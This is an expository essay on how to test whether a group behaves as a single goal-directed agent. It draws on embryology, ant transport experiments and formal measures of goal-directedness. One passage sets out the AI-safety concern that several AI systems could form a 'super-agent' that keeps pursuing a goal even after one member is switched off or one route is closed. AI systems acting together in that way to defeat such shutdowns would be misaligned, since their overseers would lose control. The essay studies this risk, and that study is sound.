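# Testing whether a group behaves as one agent: predictions under obstacles, member failure and changed environments

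## What does it mean to predict a group's behaviour from a goal?

Observers often describe a group of ants, people, robots or AI systems as one agent with a goal, such as when they say that a colony is gathering food or a company wants a bigger share of the market. The same group can also be described as many members who follow their own rules and react to their neighbours. Both descriptions may fit equally well under ordinary conditions, but they can lead to different predictions when something changes. Describing the group as having a goal implies that it will still reach that goal when its usual route is blocked or a member drops out. Biologists and philosophers have argued about this implication for more than a century, under names such as goal-directedness and teleology. It has recently become a practical question in AI safety, where researchers want to know whether many separate systems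 could end up behaving as one.

Biologists have put walls in the path of ant teams hauling a piece of food to the nest. An *agent-level model* treats the whole team as one agent. It specifies a goal (the food in the nest), what the team can detect (the direction of the nest, and the wall once the load touches it) and what the team can do (drag the load in any direction along the ground). From these we can predict, without knowing which ant pulls when, that the load will go round the wall if the team can find a way round.

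A *component-level model* starts from the ants' own rules and interactions. If each ant grips the load, pulls towards the nest, and gives way a little when its neighbours pull harder in another direction, the load hits the wall and stays there. If each ant also lets go after a while without progress and takes hold somewhere else, the load may shuffle sideways until it clears the end of the wall. So a component-level model need not predict failure. With some rules, it will predict the same outcome as the agent-level model for a short wall but a different outcome for a deep, horseshoe-shaped one.

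The wall is a *perturbation*, a change that an experimenter makes to the environment, the members or the links between members to see how the group's behaviour responds. Removing a third of the ants would be another.

The modeller must stop adjusting the models before testing them, because either can be changed afterwards to fit the result. If the load gets stuck, a defender of the agent-level model can always say that the colony did not want the food very much or could not feel where the wall ended, and a defender of the component-level model can add a rule. A *transfer test* prevents these adjustments by requiring the modeller to fit each model under some conditions, such as open ground, and then predict behaviour under conditions of a different kind, such as ground with a wall, without refitting.

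The goal also has to be specific enough that its predictions could be wrong. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of a day. Wright took their goal to be a steady level of light, and noted that an experimenter could check this with lamps. Okasha thinks the benefit to the plankton is probably escape from predators, which in nature goes along with steady light. "Keep the light steady" and "keep away from predators" therefore predict much the same movements in an undisturbed pond, but may predict different ones when an experimenter changes the light with a lamp.

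### Equifinality

The observation behind this idea came from embryos. *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy* recounts that in 1891 the German biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea-urchin egg and found that each grew into a whole larva. He had expected half-larvae, because Wilhelm Roux had earlier destroyed one of the first two cells of a frog's egg and got half an embryo from the other. Driesch then squeezed sea-urchin eggs between glass plates, so that the cells divided in abnormal planes and their nuclei ended up beside different neighbours than usual. The larvae were still normal. He concluded that no physical mechanism could do this and that some non-physical factor must steer the embryo towards its proper form, a position known as vitalism.

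*Equifinality* is the name for what Driesch saw: reaching the same end state from different starting points or by different routes. Von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, argued that it needs no steering factor at all. His argument turns on the difference between closed systems, which exchange nothing with their surroundings, and open ones, which take material in and let it out. His simplest case is a vessel in which a substance flows in at a constant rate E and reacts away in proportion to the amount Q already there:

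dQ/dt = E − kQ

Starting from an amount Q₀, the solution is

Q(t) = E/k + (Q₀ − E/k)e^(−kt)

The second term shrinks toward zero over time, and so does the effect of the starting amount. If 10 units flow in each minute and a tenth of the contents reacts each minute, the vessel settles at 100 units whether it began empty or with 500. In a closed system, by contrast, total mass stays constant, so a different starting total must leave a different final amount of at least one substance.

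That refuted Driesch's argument, but it also made equifinality seem easy to achieve, since even a vat of chemicals has it. Von Bertalanffy had hoped the property would distinguish organisms from machines, but Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality* notes that computer models of such behaviour have blurred that distinction.

The vat also falls short of the ants in its response to lasting changes. Its end state does not depend on where it started, but it does depend on E and k. If the inflow is permanently halved, the vat settles at 50 units and does not return to 100. In von Bertalanffy's more elaborate example, a cell takes in sugar faster as its own supply runs down. The cell recovers fully from a temporary disturbance, but a lasting one moves it to a new steady state. A wall across the ants' path is also a lasting change, yet an agent-level model predicts that the food will still reach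 the nest. This is a stronger claim than saying that the end state does not depend on the starting point.

Von Bertalanffy added that this kind of equifinality depends on the parts continuing to interact. Once each part runs on its own, removing one must change the final result, unless a feedback mechanism corrects for the loss.

### Persistence and plasticity

In the mid-twentieth century, several writers tried to define goal-directedness without mentioning minds. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed in 1943 that it is negative feedback, where signals from the goal correct the behaviour. In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff looked for flexible behaviour that changes with the target and the circumstances. Ernest Nagel built on both, and most later authors discuss his version, which has two behavioural signs. *Persistence* is the tendency to stay on a course towards the goal,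 or return to it, after a disturbance. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach the goal from different starting points or along different paths. Nagel's standard example is the water in mammalian blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, each at a rate that changes when the concentration drifts.

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned the two signs into numbers. For persistence they count the moves that bring an individual closer to its goal (G) out of all its moves (N), and correct for the share R that a random wanderer would make in the same place:

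P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

A random walker scores 0 and a perfect seeker scores 1. For plasticity, the score is one divided by the slope of a straight line fitted to a plot of path length to the goal against starting distance. Straight paths to the goal give a slope of 1 and so a plasticity of 1, and longer detours lower the score.

Lee and McShea tried the measures on *E. coli* bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person searching with one finger for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The bacteria had a persistence of about 0.04 over most of the channel. Since R was one half, about 52 moves in 100 went the right way, barely better than chance. Their plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where Lee and McShea drew the finishing line. Over 40 runs, the person had a persistence between 0.08 and 0.47 at most distances, higher close to the source where the heat was detectable,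 and a plasticity of only 0.18.

Lee and McShea decline to compare bacteria with people because the tasks were so different. The bacterial figure also comes only from bacteria that reached the line in the time available, so these results don't show that bacteria are more plastic than people. Their more useful finding is that the two signs vary by degree and partly independently, so whether something is goal-directed may not have a yes-or-no answer.

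The measures have serious gaps when applied to groups. They treat each path as independent of the others, which leaves out interactions between members. They also assume that the surroundings stay stable during a run. Neither demonstration included a deliberate disturbance; Lee and McShea inferred persistence from the bias in ordinary movement. Detours can also count against a group. If distance is measured in a straight line, as it was in the heat experiment, every move a team of ants makes while backing out of a dead end counts as a bad one.

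### The ball in the bowl

A ball released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it returns there if pushed aside. It is persistent and plastic, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. A marble sinking slowly through thick syrup in a shallow bowl would travel straight to the centre every time and score close to 1 on both of Lee and McShea's measures. Lee and McShea acknowledge such cases and say that the scores alone cannot show whether a system is goal-directed.

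Nagel recognised that if every process that settles into equilibrium counted as goal-directed, the term would cover nearly everything and so distinguish nothing. He therefore required a goal-directed system to have several independent variables, meaning that the laws of nature alone would allow any combination of their values. The ball fails this requirement because the force that returns it depends on its position as a matter of physical law. A steam engine with a governor meets it. The governor is a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the steam supply. When the governor is disconnected, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed, so the two vary together only because somebody connected them.

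In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau gives a counterexample to each possible reading of this reply. If the system only needs to be governed by two independent variables, a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature qualifies. If it needs two independent *restoring* forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath qualifies. Requiring the forces to work in coordination excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the blood and not to the other. If the balance must come from the way the system is built, as with the governor, then a marble in a bowl also qualifies, because the marble would no longer return to the bottom if the bowl were smashed. Bedau himself thinks the missing ingredient is value. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, while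 a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl normally benefits nothing.

His counterexamples are hard to answer if the aim is to define goal-directedness, but his alternative is not much help in designing experiments. He allows that the same marble and bowl, moving in the same way, could become part of a goal-directed system once some creature used them as an organ of balance, so no perturbation of the marble would show whether it was part of such a system.

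The reply to the ball example works better as a prediction. A goal-directed system has several independent ways of reaching its goal and will vary them as disturbances require. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, treated this variation as the central fact about behaviour. He argued that organisms can repeat a result only by continually changing what they do to offset disturbances, and that most psychologists had dismissed these changes as statistical noise. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, similarly require that an action compensate for disturbances or switch to another strategy. Bedau's magnetic pendulum has two restoring forces, but neither takes over when something obstructs the other.

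If a ridge runs across the inside of the bowl, a ball on the far side from the bottom rolls down to the ridge and stops, because reaching the bottom would mean first going uphill. An agent that could climb and whose goal was the bottom would go over the ridge. The two models therefore predict different positions for the ball after ten seconds, and an experiment can test which is right. This does not settle what goal-directedness is, since somebody could no doubt build a device that climbed ridges without having a goal.

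### Prediction as a test of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven. The *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People playing against a chess computer nearly always take the intentional stance, because following the electronics is hopeless and the program is too long to trace, while predicting that it will take an undefended queen is easy and usually right. For Dennett, anything that this strategy predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and goals in the only sense that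 matters. In AI safety, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that most discussion of goal-directed behaviour roughly uses this stance, and proposes also looking at how an agent represents its goal internally.

Predicting behaviour from a goal is an attractive way to study groups because it requires observing only what the group does, and a colony or a company has no single brain to examine. Many philosophers of collective agency instead require shared intentions, or members who consider one another's mental states, which excludes ants. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) takes the predictive approach, ascribing collective agency to a group when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. Others doubt that predictive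 success is enough, and Okasha points out that how observers recognise a goal-directed process differs from what makes it goal-directed.

A goal can be consistent with everything a group does and still predict nothing. Suppose a modeller gives an ant colony a utility function, a score for every possible outcome, that rates all outcomes the same. Whatever the ants do is then rational, because nothing else would have scored higher. Jørgensen and colleagues note that anything is an agent in this sense, and that such a model makes no false predictions only because it makes no real ones. Their formal definition of a *non-trivial* agent therefore adds a condition: the agent's rule for choosing must differ between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. A thermostat fails this condition because it follows the same rule throughout, even though it switches the heating on and off as the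 temperature changes. Jørgensen and colleagues also observe that if the modeller may pick any utility function, anything can again pass for an agent. This is why a transfer test requires the modeller to name the goal before an obstacle, such as a wall, is added.

Jørgensen and colleagues want to clarify this because they worry that several simpler AI systems might inadvertently form what they call a "super-agent", with capabilities and goals that no individual member has. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) explain how this could become dangerous. Some AI systems are safer than they might be because they are narrow, plan only a step ahead or keep no long-term memory, and a group may overcome limits that hold for each member alone. AI systems also share information, copy themselves and update their behaviour more easily than animals do, which could make it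 easier for many agents to become one.

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents such as those built on language models. They instead cited a swarm of simple, termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central coordination. They called the discussion speculative, partly because such phenomena are hard to identify in both theory and practice. The concern is still specific. If a group of AI systems did pursue a goal of its own, closing off one route to the goal or switching off one member might not stop it, and a developer who had tested the systems only individually would have had little reason to expect this.

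## Which changes make the two models disagree, and how is the winner decided?

A perturbation helps decide between the agent-level and component-level models only if they predict different results for it. Such a perturbation is a *separating perturbation*. If both models predict that the ants will get their food round a short wall, watching them do so favours neither model. To find a separating perturbation, a modeller has to write out what each model predicts for each possible change.

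A team of bicycle couriers might carry a box of blood samples from a clinic to a laboratory, with each rider covering one leg and handing the box to the next. In the agent-level model, the team's goal is to get the box to the laboratory, and the riders can see closed roads, phone each other and use any street. In one component-level model, each rider follows a fixed route and waits wherever a road is closed. Another adds a rerouting rule, so that a rider who meets a closed road tries the next street along.

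| Change | Agent-level model | Fixed routes | Fixed routes plus rerouting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A road on the usual route closes | The box arrives by another road | The box stops at the closure | The box usually arrives |
| One rider does not turn up | Another rider covers the leg | The box waits at the handover point | The box waits at the handover point |
| The laboratory moves, and the riders know | The box goes to the new address | The box goes to the old address | The box goes to the old address |
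| The laboratory shuts for good, and the riders know | The riders stop carrying boxes | The riders carry on | The riders carry on |
| A flood cuts every road to the laboratory | The box does not arrive, and the riders turn back once they know | The box does not arrive, and a rider waits at the water | The box does not arrive, and a rider keeps trying streets |

When the road is closed, the agent-level model's predictions differ from the fixed-route model's but barely from the rerouting model's. When the laboratory moves, the agent-level model's predictions differ from those of both other models. If a modeller added rules for covering absent colleagues or following a change of address, the experimenter would need a different change to tell the models apart.

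In the flood, all three models predict that the box will not arrive, so only the riders' behaviour on the way can distinguish the models. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, calls for benchmarks with controlled interventions for a similar reason. Two agents can look equivalent on an outcome measure and still behave differently.

Removing a goal needs more care than the table suggests. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none. No move brings the mouse closer to cheese, so every path is equally good, and searching looks the same as wandering at random. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse will fall into whichever way it goes. Comparing the mouse's path with the best possible path is useless in both cases. An agent-level model can still predict what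 a group will do when its goal is removed, if the model specifies what the group knows. For example, it would predict that couriers will stay at home if they have heard that the laboratory has shut, and will otherwise set off as usual.

### Conditions for a fair test

Both modellers have to write down their models before the trials, in enough detail to give a probability for every outcome. The agent-level model has to specify the agent's beliefs as well as its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments, aiming for as many good outcomes as possible. The AI has correctly learned that treatment 1 works for 60% of ordinary patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Doctors then want to use it on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The paper describes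 two sets of beliefs the AI might hold about how blood pressure, treatment and outcome are connected, both consistent with everything observed so far. With the first set, the AI expects treatment 1 to work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%, so it chooses treatment 1. With the second, it expects treatment 1 to work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so it chooses treatment 0.

An observer who knows the AI's goal and that it is competent therefore still cannot predict its choice. A modeller who had specified only the goal could explain either choice afterwards by adjusting the beliefs attributed to the AI. Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when past behaviour rules out at least one option in the changed setting. Roughly, this is more likely when the condition the experimenter imposes was already common in the past. Writing down the beliefs in an agent-level model before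 the test therefore matters most when the perturbation is unfamiliar.

The goal can be too vague. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. The couriers' goal might be "the box at the laboratory" or "the samples analysed by evening". Both goals give the same prediction unless the laboratory closes early and a hospital next door offers to do the analysis.

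The modeller also has to estimate what the group can do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the lack of a goal, so its grid tests include layout changes that keep the task equally difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard credit Tom Everitt and colleagues with another approach, which is to measure an agent's abilities in separate controlled tasks and then work out the best it could do with those abilities. In either case, the estimate has to come from trials other than the ones that will decide the test. Otherwise the modeller could explain away any failure by saying that the group had the goal but lacked the ability.

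Both modellers should have the same data. If one has watched the couriers deal with roadworks and the other has seen only open roads, the test compares their observations instead of their models. The component-level model must also be one that its supporters would build. A model in which cyclists stop at a barrier and never try another route is too easy to beat.

Some trials should be ones where the agent-level model predicts failure. Capable groups succeed at most of what they attempt, so a model that always predicted success would score well whatever the reason for their success. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes changes that an agent knows about before it settles on a policy from changes made afterwards. If the laboratory moves and nobody tells the couriers, both the agent-level model and the fixed-route model predict delivery to the old address. If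 the couriers are told, the agent-level model predicts delivery to the new address, while the fixed-route model still predicts delivery to the old one. Running both versions therefore tests the agent-level model on a predicted failure and distinguishes it from the fixed-route model.

### Scoring the predictions

Suppose an experimenter closes the couriers' usual road in ten trials, and the box reaches the laboratory in seven. Beforehand, the agent-level model gave delivery a probability of 0.9 in each trial. The fixed-route model gave it 0.2, since a closed road sometimes reopens in time. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not alter the chances in another, we can multiply the probabilities that a model gave to the ten results:

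Agent-level model: 0.9⁷ × 0.1³ ≈ 0.000478

Fixed-route model: 0.2⁷ × 0.8³ ≈ 0.00000655

Dividing 0.000478 by 0.00000655 gives a *likelihood ratio* of about 73 to 1 for the agent-level model. Someone who first thought the two models equally likely should now favour the agent-level model by the same ratio.

The rerouting model gave delivery a probability of 0.7 beforehand:

Rerouting model: 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ ≈ 0.00222

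This model beats the agent-level model by about 4.6 to 1. Both comparisons use the same courier behaviour and differ only in the rival model, so the ratio of 73 to 1 mostly measured how bad the fixed-route model was.

The agent-level model loses to the rerouting model because of the three failures. It gives each delivery a probability of 0.9, compared with the rerouting model's 0.7, so the seven deliveries favour it by a factor of about 5.8. But it gives each failure a probability of only 0.1, compared with 0.3, so the three failures favour the rerouting model by a factor of 27. A coin toss gives the whole record a probability of 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098, about twice the agent-level model's figure. A model can therefore beat a weak rival by 73 to 1 and still predict worse than a coin toss.

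The error may lie only in the estimate of the couriers' ability. An agent-level model with the same goal and a probability of 0.7, also written down beforehand, would have tied with the rerouting model. Further trials with the same closed road could never have broken the tie, because both models would give every result the same probability. The experimenter would have to move the laboratory or try some other change for which the models' predictions differ.

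The gap between the predictions also determines how many trials a test needs. If the couriers really deliver nine times in ten, it takes about 3 trials on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the fixed-route model, but about 26 to reach the same odds against the rerouting model.

This arithmetic depends on the trials being independent, and they may not be if the team learns. For example, the three failures may have come first, and then one rider found a detour that everybody used for the remaining seven days. The team would then have solved the problem once, so counting seven separate successes would exaggerate the evidence. A model that included learning could predict the order of the results as well as their number.

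### Goals fitted after the fact

A modeller who waits for the results can build a model that fits them much better than any of these. After the ten trials, she could say that the team wanted to deliver in the seven trials when it delivered and wanted to rest in the other three. Her model gives the record a probability of 1, which is about 450 times the probability the rerouting model gives it.

Before the trials, she would have had to choose this goal from 1,024 similar ones, one for each possible sequence of ten deliveries and rests. If she had spread her confidence evenly over them, she would have given the record a probability of 1/1,024, the same as ten fair coin tosses would, and she would have lost to the rerouting model by about 2.3 to 1.

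Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the general problem in mathematical terms. They split behaviour into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in each situation:

p(R) = π

Given only π, any reward function will do, because some planner turns it into π. The planner can simply ignore the reward and output π regardless. Alternatively, the planner can be a sensible one that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward can be made to fit:

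R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

Here s is a situation and a is an action, so the agent gets a reward for doing whatever it does.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot rule out such contrived accounts by preferring simpler ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. For a contrived pair, this program is only slightly longer than one that describes the policy alone, so the pair is among the simplest that fit. A realistic account of human goals and biases takes a longer program to describe.

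Unlike the observer in a transfer test, their observer already knows the complete policy and has nothing left to predict. "The couriers want to do whatever they do" gives no prediction for the day the laboratory moves, because nobody yet knows what they will do. Requiring the goal to be named beforehand therefore excludes goals like this one.

But no perturbation can resolve one of Armstrong and Mindermann's cases. If we take any planner and reward, reverse the reward so that good becomes bad, and reverse the planner so that it seeks the worst outcome, the new pair produces the same behaviour in every situation. A team that wants the box delivered and plans well behaves exactly like a team that wants it lost but always chooses the worst actions for that goal. The modeller therefore has to assume something about how the group plans, and an agent-level model normally assumes that the group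 chooses actions it can expect to serve its goal.

### Agents against devices

Researchers have proposed several formal ways to decide whether a goal describes a system well. Jørgensen and colleagues, who use causal abstraction to extend the idea to groups, note that none of the earlier definitions formally considers collective agents. Anyone applying those definitions to a team needs to know what each one compares the goal with.

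Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of the same system. A *device* responds to its inputs by a rule, and an *agent* acts to maximise a utility function. Since nobody knows which rule or which utility function is the right one, Orseau and colleagues average over many of each:

M_device = Σ w_d × P(actions | inputs, rule d)

M_agent = Σ w_u × P(actions | inputs, utility function u)

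The weights w are the probabilities that the observer gives to each rule or utility function before seeing anything, and they add up to 1 within each average. If the observer starts with equal confidence in the two descriptions, then by Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Averaging over goals chosen in advance guards against picking a goal afterwards to fit the results, for the same reason that the 1,024 courier goals did no better than a coin flip.

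Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent model, the triangle's goal is one of the balloons, and it takes a shortest path there except for occasional wrong moves. In the device model, the triangle follows a rule in which each move depends only on its previous move and the kind of square in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules of this kind.

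Each description's score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the path. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description scored 11.31 and the device description 18.16, giving odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of the agent description. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description won by 18.01 to 37.48. The agent description also won when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because simple rules explained that path even less well.

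In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. With a single fixed goal, the agent description scored 92.14, worse than the device description's 64.49 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, the agent description scored 30.30 and won easily. Their model treats a switch as less likely as the run goes on, and allowing for one slightly worsens the agent description's score even when no switch happens. A modeller may therefore allow a group's goal to change, provided that the model includes the probability of a change from the start.

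Because the method compares only two models, it can give one a high probability even when neither describes the behaviour well. When the triangle chose its moves at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device. The device model scored 141.64 and the agent model 144.11, where lower is better. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than both.

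For a group, the more serious problem is that the device is a rule for the same single triangle, not a component-level model with separate members. Applied to the couriers, the method would compare two models of the whole team, one in which it pursues a goal and one in which it follows a reflex. The goal model could easily win that comparison and still lose to a model of four riders who each follow their own rule. A larger class of devices would be harder to beat. If the class contained every possible program, it would include an imitation of every agent, so the agent description could never win by more than a fixed amount.

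### Goals against random choice

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a verdict. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, and it measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. For a single choice among n options, it is

MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where E is the average over the choices d that the system actually makes in situations s. P_β is the prediction from the goal:

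P_β(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

U(d, s) is the expected utility of option d in situation s, and the sum runs over all options d′. β measures competence. At β = 0, the formula predicts random choice, and as β grows, it assigns more probability to the best option. The measure uses the best-fitting β, so an agent can score well without being perfect.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting prediction has an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing has −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would score the same, because the utility function predicts both behaviours equally well.

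An easier goal produces a lower score. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal behaviour on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. When they widened the target from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More ways of moving now led to success, so success was weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. When an algorithm searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36. Such a search can find a goal narrower than the real one. Here, the optimal path always led to the nearest target squares, so "reach those squares" predicted the behaviour better than the true goal did.

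Random choice is a much weaker baseline than a component-level model. If each courier trial on open roads were one choice between a street that leads to the laboratory and one that does not, riders on fixed routes would choose correctly every time and score the maximum of 0.69. They would count as perfectly goal-directed on this measure, even though they would stop at the first barrier.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score describes behaviour only under the conditions in which it was measured. They suggest that measuring it under interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely correlate with them. They also warn that the score depends heavily on which variables define the goal. If a goal can be defined over a system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, which is the same problem as Armstrong and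 Mindermann's contrived reward. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend defining goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up.

A goal that the system cannot affect always scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score in that case, so it does not show that the mouse in the empty maze has no interest in cheese. They conclude that such measures describe only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. This is a serious objection to reading the score as an amount of agency, but a much weaker one to comparing predictions, because that comparison is meant to measure how well two models fit.

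### Adapting to different consequences

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if the same actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it would not change if somebody widened the pipe. Kenton and colleagues criticise Orseau and colleagues' method because it is based only on what a system actually does, so it could classify the rock as an agent.

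Their own example is another mouse, on ice. It chooses left or right, and it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips to the opposite side with probability 0.75, choosing left becomes better and gets the cheese with probability 0.7. A mouse that wants the cheese and has had the chance to learn about the new ice should start choosing left, even though the cheese is usually on the right.

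Kenton and colleagues call the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the placing of the cheese *mechanisms*. The experimenter changes one mechanism, M, from m to m′, holds all the others fixed except the rule for choosing, and looks for a difference:

P(rule | do(M = m), others fixed) ≠ P(rule | do(M = m′), others fixed)

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. A difference shows that the mouse's rule responds to M, but the reason might have nothing to do with cheese. The experimenter therefore also cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its consequences, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it does. If the mouse was choosing for the sake of the cheese, its rule should then stop responding to where the cheese is. To test whether the mouse values something for its own sake, the experimenter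 cuts the link between that thing and its effects. For example, if the mouse stops caring where it stands once its position no longer affects whether it finds cheese, it valued the position only as a means.

This test comes closest to the perturbations in the table, because the experimenter must change the world, not just watch it. But it has no rival model. It compares the system before the change with the same system afterward, so the baseline is in effect "nothing changes". The fixed-route couriers would fail. Couriers with enough separate rules for responding to news might pass, and the test would not show whether a goal or the collection of rules predicted their response better.

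The verdict also depends on where the experimenter draws the boundary of the system. A thermostat on its own fails the test because it always follows the same rule. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because they would have built it differently if heaters cooled the air. Likewise, an AI system whose training has finished usually fails, while the training process that produced it passes. MacDermott and colleagues add that the verdict can depend on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms, even when the causal relationships are otherwise the same.

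A further difficulty with groups is that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm can count two agents as one. In their example, a person and a robot helper share a utility function, but only the person knows what it rewards. The algorithm assigns all the decisions to one agent, which they consider a mistake. It groups decisions by the utility they serve, so it cannot tell a team of separate agents with the same aim from one collective agent.

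### A rival built from members

*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to providing a real component-level rival. Its game has three hunters, two stags and two hares on a grid. A hunter can catch a hare alone for 1 point. Catching a stag earns 20 points to share, but at least two hunters must enter its square at the same time.

In their model, hunters who form a team plan as one "team-agent" that controls all their moves and maximises their total reward. Hunters outside a team plan separately, each for their own reward. After each move, the model updates its confidence in every possible arrangement of teams:

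P(arrangement | moves) ∝ P(arrangement) × Π P(move | position, arrangement)

where Π means multiplying over all the moves so far. This is the calculation from the courier example, with a starting probability for each arrangement and a model of the separate members as one of the competitors. It can also find that two of the hunters are acting as one while the third is on its own, a possibility that a simple choice between "one agent" and "many parts" leaves out.

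A single move was often enough to show which hunters were working together. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag until one turned aside for a hare, and the model immediately stopped classifying them as a team. Shum and colleagues also compared the full model with one that had no joint planning, in which each hunter only responds to what it expects the others to do. The full model better matched people's predictions of what the hunters would do next.

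That last result is about people's expectations, because Shum and colleagues scored the models against the judgements of 37 human observers and not against the hunters' actual next moves. They showed that joint planning is a good model of how people interpret groups, but did not test whether it is also a good model of the groups themselves. The group members in their models also each plan towards a reward, so a rival model made of ants that pull, yield and let go would need quite different rules.

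Such component-level models get harder to build as groups grow. Shum and colleagues report that their calculations scale poorly with the number of agents. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the same problem with only two mice, since each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. For a colony of thousands, the component-level model will have to be simplified, and an agent-level model may outperform it only because of what the simplification left out.

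## How do groups deal with obstacles they have not met before?

Longhorn crazy ants (*Paratrechina longicornis*) bring home food that is too heavy for one ant by gripping it from all sides and moving it together. Since 2016, researchers have tested such groups with walls, dead ends, strings, labyrinths and a puzzle that people also find hard. They film the load from above and compare its path with the one a model predicts. They have tested models of individual ants and models of the group as a single navigator, but none of these experiments compared a model of each kind with both specified in advance.

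### Obstacles of increasing difficulty

In *Collective strategy for obstacle navigation during cooperative transport by ants* (2016), McCreery, Dix and colleagues gave pieces of tuna to ants from four colonies in Arizona. Once a group had carried its piece at least 10 cm, the experimenters put one of three Lego obstacles in its way. The *wall* blocked the direct route to the nest, but the group could go around either side. The *cul-de-sac* also had side walls, so the group had to carry the tuna away from the nest to get out. The *trap* was a cul-de-sac with a door that the experimenters closed behind the group.

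They chose these shapes because different navigation strategies predict different results for them:

| Strategy | Wall | Cul-de-sac | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the nest, with no way of agreeing on another direction | Stuck | Stuck | Stuck |
| Follow the obstacle's edge until the way towards the nest is open | Gets past | Stuck | Stuck |
| Follow the edge, and leave it only when nearer the nest than ever before | Gets past by the shortest route | Gets out by the shortest route | Searches for ever |
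| The same, but give up on returning to ground already covered | Gets past by the shortest route | Gets out by the shortest route | Gives up |

Apart from the first row, these are all agent-level models, and they differ only in how able they take the group to be.

The groups got past the wall in all 22 trials, taking 1.01 minutes on average, and their paths were about 2.5 times as long as the shortest route. They got out of the cul-de-sac in all 19 trials, taking 5.99 minutes on average, and their paths were 6.3 times as long as the shortest route.

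The 19 escapes rule out the strategy of following the edge until the way towards the nest is open, because that strategy gives each escape a probability of zero. The long paths rule out both of the stronger strategies, which predict a ratio of 1 for each obstacle. A wide range of intermediate strategies with some randomness remains possible, partly because the predictions for them were so weak. McCreery and colleagues had predicted beforehand that groups using these strategies would solve both obstacles by indirect routes, but not how indirect the routes would be or how long they would take.

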